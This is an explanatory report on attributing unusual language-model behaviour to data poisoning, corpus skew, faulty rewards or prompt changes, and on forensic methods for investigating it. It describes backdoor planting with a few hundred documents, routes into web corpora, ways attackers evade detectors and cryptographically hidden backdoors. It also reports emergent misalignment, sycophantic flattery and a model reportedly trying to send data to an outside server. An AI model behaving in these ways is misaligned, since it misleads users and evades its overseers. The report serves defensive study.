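# Attributing a model's behaviour to poisoned data or to ordinary corpus bias: what provenance records and mechanistic evidence can show

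## What can cause an unusual model behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text it receives when somebody uses it. Attributing a behaviour means finding out whether it came from the weights or from that text and, if it came from the weights, which training data or rewards were responsible. The same odd output can come from an attack or an accident. Data poisoning means placing or altering training data on purpose to change what a model does. Corpus skew is an uneven or biased pattern in training data that nobody placed there to change the model. People who investigate such cases often treat three separate questions as one: which data caused the behaviour, whether somebody planted those data, and who did it.

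### How training shapes a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), a broad, lightly filtered collection of scraped documents takes up 90% of this computation for the open model OLMo 3, and a smaller, cleaner set takes up the rest. The broad collection is about four terabytes, so even researchers with full access to it work from samples.

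Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs requests with the answers the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. A few thousand examples can change a model's manner a great deal.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of example answers to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals may cover correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the result. A behaviour that arises at this stage may therefore be caused by a scoring rule rather than by any training document.

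### Deliberate poisoning

A poisoner usually aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the long-held assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. In this joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the team pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger,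 then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. To detect this, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable a text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 indicated visibly degraded text.

In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. One hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the effect was much the same. An investigator therefore cannot rule out a few hundred suspect documents as the cause just because they are a tiny share of the corpus.

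The figure of 250 comes from testing one crude behaviour, though. Producing gibberish after a trigger is easy to learn and measure, and the result does not show that the same number of documents would plant something subtler, such as a slant on one topic or a flaw in one kind of code. In further tests, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the trigger switched the output from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and in the German case further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

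An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identify public discussion interfaces, where anyone can add text to somebody else's web page, as a workable route. Much of this text may never reach a model, because crawlers miss it or filters remove it. The same team built a method called HalfLife to estimate how much gets through.

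### A policy the developer trained in

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model to behave in ways that look like the result of tampering. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had filtered safety-relevant requests and refusals out of this model's post-training data (the data for the stages after pretraining) and then rewarded it for answering every query. An outsider who saw it answer a dangerous request might well suspect a backdoor.

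A deliberately chosen policy can still lead to behaviour that nobody chose. The helpful-only model scored 7% on the researchers' measure of misalignment (malicious intent towards people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts) because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Even if records show that a developer wanted a model that answers everything, they would not show that the developer wanted it to suggest suicide.

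### Unintended generalisation from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that nobody wrote into the data. The standard example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues named and reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The user had not asked for insecure code, and the answers carried no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, with content that appeared nowhere in the training examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) lists willingness to kill humans and talk of taking over the world; *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) adds praise of Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

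According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), control models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, did not change in this way. Fine-tuning on code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the change. The educational control is less clear-cut, because Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset does give misaligned answers when a question echoes the wording of the training prompts. This harmless wording is a natural trigger, meaning that it works like a backdoor trigger but no attacker planted it.

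Emergent misalignment occurs in some large models but is absent in many smaller ones, so an investigator cannot assume it without testing the model in question. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers at a rate of 20% on eight questions selected afterwards as interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the finding in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models, each on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds. Only two of the 12 showed the effect on both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is consistent with this pattern, reporting a fall in alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models that also have more than 200 billion parameters.

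Broad misalignment can also arise without insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance caused it, while correct advice in the same fields did not. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers caused similar misalignment.

Searching the fine-tuning data for text that resembles the bad output would find nothing, because the examples that caused it are insecure Python code. Finding those examples would not show whether the harm was intended, because a careless contractor and a saboteur could deliver the same file.

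### A faulty reward

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

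Each click may have been an honest opinion, but the clicks' combined effect and the weight they were given caused the problem. OpenAI's post describes no retraining without the new signal, so the clicks are a plausible but untested contributor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another misdirected reward, which led to stray goblin metaphors.

### Corpus skew and accidents in the data

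The best-measured example of skew is political. Ceron and colleagues classified samples from the training data of three open model families and found left-leaning documents 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. They then compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. They call this relationship associative rather than causal. Another reason for caution is that the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's opinions would match almost any of these corpora about as well as the one it trained on.

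Causal evidence requires changing the corpus and training again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying the amount of text about AI systems in each one's training data. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them. The general tone of a corpus can evidently change a model's behaviour even when there is no trigger and no single document is responsible.

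Text from state media is ordinary corpus bias if a ministry wrote it for its own citizens, but poisoning if the ministry wrote the same article to reach web crawlers. The text alone may not reveal which it is. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that models lean further towards the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result they describe as correlational.

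Accidents can also be small and specific enough to look planted. In 2025 researchers noticed the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" in published papers and in the output of several models. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) calls it a "digital fossil". According to the AI Incident Database, the term reportedly began with a scanning error that merged unrelated words in scientific texts from the 1950s, and a mistranslation from Farsi later reinforced it. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, that models older than GPT-3 do not produce the phrase, which helped his team date its arrival and identify Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the likely source.

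### Causes outside training

A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation, can cause unusual behaviour without any change to the model's weights. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. According to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the change had bypassed the company's code review. Because the change was in the prompt, a search of the training data would not have found it.

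Prompt and training can also act together. After Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI removed a directive from the chatbot's instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that earlier changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and noted that such models are first trained on unfiltered online data (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). On that reading, the directive led Grok to reproduce content it had learned in pretraining.

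Outside text can also reach a model during use, through a web page it retrieves or its stored memory of a user. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes how companies hide instructions in the "summarise with AI" buttons on their sites, telling assistants to treat a brand as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Its researchers call the practice "AI recommendation poisoning", but it is not data poisoning in the sense used here because it doesn't change the training data.

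Chance can also cause unusual behaviour. A model normally draws each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get a harmless answer 99 times and a shocking one the next. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, with 100 answers per question, three questions drew misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. If the true rate is 1.4%, a tester who asks ten times has about a 13% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and one who asks a hundred times still has a 24% chance of missing it. A short test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour never occurs, and a single screenshot of it gives little indication of how often it does.

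### Six claims an investigation may make

An investigation of an odd behaviour can end at any of six successive claims. Each claim requires all the evidence needed for the previous one, plus more.

1. **The behaviour is real.** It recurs under known conditions, at a rate that repeated sampling can estimate.
2. **It is in the weights.** It persists when the investigator removes the system prompt, retrieved text and stored memory. The Grok incident of May 2025, on xAI's account, fails here.
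3. **It entered at a given stage.** A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training) from before that stage lacks the behaviour, and one from after it has it.
4. **Given data caused it.** Training without those data, and otherwise in the same way, does not produce the behaviour. The comparison of secure with insecure code comes close to this standard; the political correlations do not reach it.
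5. **The data were placed to cause it.** This is a claim about a person's purpose, and it needs the causal claim as well. The 100 documents that Souly and colleagues planted without success show why: somebody put them there to create a backdoor, and no backdoor resulted.
6. **A given party placed them.** Anyone can post text on the public web, and two authors with different motives can post the same words. Naming one of them takes evidence that links a person or an organisation to the act, such as account logs, edit histories or messages, and a model's weights hold none of these.

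## Why a planted trigger can look like a natural one

An investigator who has traced a behaviour to certain training examples still has to find out whether somebody planted them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that there is no general difference between how planted and ordinary examples affect training. They studied image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns whatever patterns help to predict the label, and a trigger is one such pattern. Without some assumption about the data or the attack, an investigator cannot distinguish the trigger from patterns that occur naturally in the data.

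They give two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs and kept the correct labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". In the second, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and pasting a small tennis ball into an unrelated picture was enough to make the model predict "tennis ball". By most definitions the ball is a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it.

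### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Its support is the set of training examples that have the property. They measure a model's output on an example as a margin, which is the model's score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. A positive margin means the model chooses the given label, which for a poisoned example is the one the attacker wants. The feature's output function, g(k), is the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly k of the training examples had it. The average covers many models, each trained on a random subset of the data and tested only on examples outside that subset.

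The strength of a feature is the gain from one more training example:

s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few more photographs of it quickly improve accuracy on that breed, whereas sky and grass are weak features. To test how strong a trigger is, researchers put a small red square on 1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and gave them all the same label. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more red-square pictures a model had trained on, the larger its margin on other red-square pictures, while its margin on clean pictures stayed the same.

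The table below uses invented numbers for a planted cue and a rare natural cue, each with five supporting examples.

| k | g(k), planted hat | s(k), planted hat | g(k), natural tennis ball | s(k), natural tennis ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2.5 | −4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | – |

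Both margins turn positive at the second example, and both rise by 7.0 in total. Any other statistic calculated from the curves will also match, because it starts from the same six numbers. A rule based on the curves must therefore flag both the hat and the ball, or neither. If such curves are equally common among planted and natural cues, the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another) is 1. The curves show that examples containing the cue caused the behaviour, but not how those examples got into the dataset.

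Real curves may not coincide like this. The hat and the tennis ball show that planted and natural triggers can have the same effect, but two examples are not enough to estimate how often an investigator would be unable to tell them apart.

### What detection methods assume

If detection is impossible without assumptions, every working method must make at least one, and Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds. Many methods assume that poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations, so they look for outliers there. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples whose representations resemble those of clean ones.

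Other methods assume that the trigger has a particular form, usually that it is small. The hat does not fit such assumptions. Size is also a poor guide because natural triggers can be small and planted ones large, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *EX-RAY*. They studied models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the American research agency IARPA, in which the planted polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When they set a leading scanner to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models.

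Another approach assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label attacks can violate this assumption. The poisoner adds the trigger only to correctly labelled examples, like the cats with hats, so the model can still learn something true from them.

The remaining methods assume that features found in more clean examples than an attacker could fake are enough for good accuracy. A model that relies only on those features can be guaranteed to resist any attack below a certain size. In real datasets, however, many useful features occur in only a few examples, so the guarantee covers only attacks that use few poisoned examples, unless the developer accepts a less accurate model.

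### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If the trigger has p supporting examples and each model trains on a fraction α of the data, they assume that for some positive δ

s(αp) for the trigger ≥ δ + s(αp) for any other feature with p supporting examples.

The argument is that a model trained without poisoned data should ignore the trigger, so g(0) is low. A working backdoor needs a high g(p), so the curve must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one instead. This makes sense for a defender who wants to remove whatever an attacker could exploit, but an investigator who followed the same rule would wrongly conclude that somebody had planted the natural feature.

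They tested the idea on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with between 1.5% and 10% of the images poisoned, and trained 100,000 small models for each. They used these models to estimate how much including each training image changed the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly affected one another, and scored each image by how often it appeared in such a group. The scores ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one between 74% and 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the team removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on images containing the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

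The scores are much weaker evidence that someone planted a trigger. The team usually removed the top 10% of images, so where only 1.5% were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. The procedure would also remove the top 10% of an unpoisoned dataset, but the team did not test this case, since all eight test datasets contained a planted trigger.

The assumption failed in one of the eight cases. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the data held so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% solved the problem. The researchers could diagnose the failure because they knew which images they had poisoned, but an investigator would not know this. The assumption also applies only to features that appear in the same number of examples, so a natural feature with more or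 fewer examples could still be stronger than the trigger.

### Natural triggers in clean models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer code. They counted as a trigger any fixed change to the input that makes the model give a wrong answer but would not change a person's answer. They found 315, with at least one in every model. The best existing scanner, designed for planted triggers, found 65.

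One ImageNet classifier assigned 94% of the validation images to a single wrong class when a natural trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, was added. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews could reverse a model's classification of them as positive or negative in 90% of test cases. Every text model tested had a trigger of ten words or fewer that worked more than 80% of the time.

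The main cause appears to be the training data. Tao and colleagues constructed triggers on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on models with other architectures trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers worked over 70% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This suggests corpus bias, with the models learning the same accidental patterns from the same pictures.

The total of 315 depends on a generous definition of a trigger, which includes replacing half of one picture with half of another. That replacement changed the answer 99.95% of the time. The total also depends on the downloaded models being clean. Even so, natural triggers are common enough that finding a trigger is weak evidence of an attack.

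Some results do separate planted triggers from natural ones. The closest natural equivalents to WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture, worked only 31.5% of the time on average, so finding a reliable trigger of this kind would be evidence of planting. A test called STRIP blends a suspect picture with clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. The answer tends to stay the same when the picture contains a planted patch, but STRIP mostly missed natural triggers because they mix with the ordinary features of the other pictures. These differences help against cruder attacks, but a poisoner can avoid them by using a natural-looking cue such as a hat.

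### Extending the argument to language models

An attacker can use many kinds of trigger in text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists writing style, sentence structure and logical conditions alongside rare words, and notes that clean-label attacks on text remain little studied. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger can also be short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Any large corpus already contains many natural examples of a given style or sentence structure.

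The planted behaviour can look ordinary too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a worked example in which a small model agrees with the user's wrong answer whenever the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". GPT-4o developed a similar tendency to agree without any attacker, because OpenAI trained it with a faulty reward. In the worked example, the odd phrase is much stronger evidence of planting than the behaviour is.

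Planted triggers may also use the same internal components as natural behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters with a backdoor, planted in pretraining, that switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in normally encoding the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads) of 0.18 to 0.43. The researchers conclude that the trigger takes over existing components and does not form a new circuit. An investigator should therefore not expect a planted trigger to have its own separate components. However, the study compared the trigger with ordinary language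 processing, not with a natural trigger, and the heads that the lists do not share might still distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests whether backdoors with different triggers, behaviours and methods of attack share an internal mechanism that a detector could use. Khaddaj and colleagues say every detector must rely on an assumption about attacks, and this one still would. The mechanism would be evidence that a trigger was planted only if it were absent from natural triggers, such as the harmless wording that sets off misaligned answers in some fine-tuned models.

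### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Planted and natural triggers may not differ in any measurable way, and even when they do differ, cryptography can hide the difference. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants the model to pass every test the bank can run, yet approve any application that the company has slightly altered.

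One way to plant a trigger in any classifier is to add a checker for digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A valid signature in the input overrides the model's normal answer. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who inspects the model's internals might still notice the checker, because this method does nothing to hide it.

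A second construction stays hidden even when someone can inspect all the weights and training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but rigs the random numbers, so that the weights contain a hidden pattern but look like ordinary noise. Finding the pattern without the key would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. To rule out this attack, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or obtain proof that the company generated them honestly.

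Both results concern a malicious trainer. Someone who only posts documents on the web controls neither the model's design nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of it. They also leave open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive further training. Their theorems therefore justify caution about a model from an untrusted supplier, but they do not show that poisoned web data is impossible to find.

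### What outside information can add

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attack when the range of possible training examples is infinite. For any detector, some combination of clean data and attack reduces it to guessing, even if the detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data. With a finite range, universal detection is practical only when the range is very small, which rules out ordinary text and images.

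Detection becomes possible if poisoned examples never resemble clean ones, or if the investigator knows enough about the attack. Suppose that the investigator knows both distributions and that a clean and a poisoned dataset are equally likely. The error rate of the best test is then at least

½ − ½nD,

where n is the expected number of poisoned examples and D is the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 250 poisoned documents and a D of 0.001, the best test would still be wrong at least 37.5% of the time. The bound stops being a constraint when poisoned documents look very different from clean ones.

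Many attackers have a reason to make a planted trigger differ from natural cues. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed attackers who can change only the data. They found that a trigger of a given size is most effective when it shifts the input in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. Anyone who has clean data for comparison can also notice a cue more easily if it is rare in that data.

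In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues use known-clean examples to help tell natural triggers from planted ones. When a scanner finds a trigger that makes a model mistake one class for another, their method checks whether the trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If so, it treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. The method would also treat a planted trigger as natural if it were made from the target class's ordinary features.

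An investigator can confirm that suspect data caused a behaviour by training a reference model without them, but this doesn't show that somebody planted the data. Leaving out the pictures of cats with hats should remove the hat trigger, just as leaving out the tennis-ball photographs should remove the natural one. To show that somebody pasted in the hats, the investigator would need records of how the pictures entered the dataset.

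## Confirming the behaviour and finding the training stage it came from

Before searching the training data for a cause, an investigator needs to know that the behaviour recurs, that it comes from the weights, and roughly when in training it appeared. The investigator first saves any evidence that will soon disappear, then defines the behaviour precisely enough to count it and measures how often it occurs with and without the suspected cue. The investigator then repeats the test without the system prompt or retrieved text, and again on earlier checkpoints.

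### Saving the evidence that disappears first

Ordinary computer forensics has a rule that investigators should collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, apply this rule to AI systems. They rank nine kinds of evidence, starting with the one that disappears soonest:

1. the memory of the chip that runs the model, which the next request may overwrite
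2. the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents
3. network traffic and calls to outside tools while they are in transit
4. the working memory of the server
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for material to add to the prompt
7. saved records of what an agent (a model that acts through software tools) did and remembered
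8. checkpoints and weights
9. training data and the records of where they came from

Investigators can rarely recover the chip's memory unless somebody set up recording tools before the incident. When a chatbot gives an odd answer, the most urgent thing to save is usually the full text the model received. Without it, investigators may be unable to tell whether the answer came from the weights or from a line in the system prompt, as it did in the Grok incident of May 2025. A useful record also includes the time, the model's version and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. For files such as logs and datasets, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the contents.

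A provider may also update or withdraw a model without notice, so an outsider who repeats a prompt a month later may be testing different weights. Providers don't yet offer what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model and settings that produced it, so an outsider has to take the version name on trust. Open-weight models avoid this problem because an investigator can download and keep a copy.

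### What each level of access allows

What an investigator can save and test depends on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels.

| Access | What the investigator has | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, checkpoints, training data and training settings | Comparing checkpoints, scoring training examples, inspecting the model's internals |
| Grey-box | Logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and tool records, but no weights or training data | Replaying the incident with parts removed, tracing an injected instruction |
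| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and response times | Repeated prompting, building a substitute model that imitates the original |

They illustrate the levels with an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. With grey-box access, the firm can show that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's developer has white-box access and links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. A regulator with black-box access can show that the harmful answers are systematic, but then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

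Customers or regulators are often the first to notice the harm, but the developer usually holds the training data and checkpoints, which last longest and are the most useful evidence on whether somebody poisoned the model.

In their example, Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the provider's conclusion as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low. Access is only a rough guide to confidence. A developer who finds suspicious examples in a dataset has weaker evidence of a cause than an outsider who runs a controlled experiment. Real cases also fall between the levels of access. For example, someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but usually no training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their scheme as a first scaffold, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

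### Measuring the behaviour

A complaint that a model "writes bad code for some customers" is too vague to test. The investigator needs a rule that anyone can apply with the same result, such as counting a particular word or checking each program against a list of security flaws. It is safest to settle the rule and the test questions before seeing any results. Betley and colleagues, for example, found far more emergent misalignment on the questions they selected afterwards than on those they had chosen in advance.

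The next step is to send prompts that differ only in the suspected cue. If the cue is the phrase "based in Tibet", the test also needs neutral phrases, such as "based in Portugal", because a comparison with no phrase at all would mix the effect of mentioning Tibet with the effect of adding any detail about the customer. The investigator should send all the versions in random order over the same period, in case the provider changes the model partway through. Whoever scores the answers should not know which version produced them.

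The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference. If a model writes vulnerable code 19% of the time without a cue and 27.2% of the time with it, an investigator needs about 410 independent answers for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 120 cues raises this to about 1,000 answers for each, because with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance unless the threshold is stricter. Screening many cues with a few answers each, then retesting the strongest one on new tasks, requires fewer answers.

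Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from its competitor Alibaba, had tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

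Cohere therefore took a shortcut by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it fill in the rest, which sometimes produced the addresses of Alibaba's servers. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports critics' objection that this steered the model towards the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurs unaided. The critics are right about frequency, but the shortcut still gives some information about which addresses the model has learned to associate with such commands. Cohere maintains that the original attempt happened without such help, and it published the raw records and a script so others could check. It could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. If Alibaba's training exercises routinely stored files on the company's own servers, the model could have learned the behaviour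 by accident.

### Removing everything outside the weights

After measuring how often the behaviour occurs, the investigator repeats the test in a new conversation with no system prompt, retrieved documents, stored memory or tools. If the behaviour persists at a similar rate, the weights are enough to produce it. If it disappears, restoring these components one at a time shows which of them matters.

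If the behaviour disappears when the system prompt is removed, training may still be the source, because the prompt may trigger something the model learned in training. If the suspected cue is in the system prompt, the investigator keeps the cue and removes everything else in the prompt, then tries moving the cue into the user's message.

Commercial services complicate the test because a provider can add hidden instructions or filter answers before the user sees them. A customer can delete its own system prompt but not the provider's. The cleanest solution is to download the weights and run them on a separate machine, but if the weights aren't open, only the provider can do the equivalent.

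### Comparing checkpoints

If the behaviour is in the weights, running the same prompts on earlier checkpoints can show when it appeared. The investigator can start with the checkpoints from the end of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the behaviour is missing from one and present in the next, the investigator can search the checkpoints saved in between. Testing the middle one each time halves the range, so six rounds narrow 64 intervals to one. This works only if the behaviour appears once and then stays. If it builds up gradually, plotting its rate across all of training is more informative.

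A model that has only been pretrained continues text and may not answer questions. If the test consists of questions, the behaviour may seem to come from fine-tuning simply because that is when the model learned to answer them. One solution is to give every checkpoint the beginning of a document, such as a half-written program, and compare the probability each one assigns to the suspicious continuation.

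A model may also learn the basis for a behaviour at one training stage and first show the behaviour at a later one. During pretraining, for example, a model can learn to associate a group of people with crime, but show this association only after fine-tuning has taught it to adapt its answers to the customer. A checkpoint comparison would then trace the behaviour to fine-tuning, although the association came from the pretraining corpus.

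Outsiders usually have far fewer checkpoints. They can compare a published base model with the finished version, or compare successive releases, as Witzenberger did to find when "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared. Comparing successive releases shows when a behaviour appeared, but rarely which training stage introduced it, because the releases differ in many ways at once.

### An outside investigation: DeepSeek-R1

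In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political cues affect the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model what kind of customer it was writing code for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and had 121 versions, including one with no added detail. The team ran every task five times with each version, which made 250 prompts per version and 30,250 for each model tested.

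A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one person scored 85 randomly selected answers by the same rules. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, but with only 85 answers, the true figure could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%.

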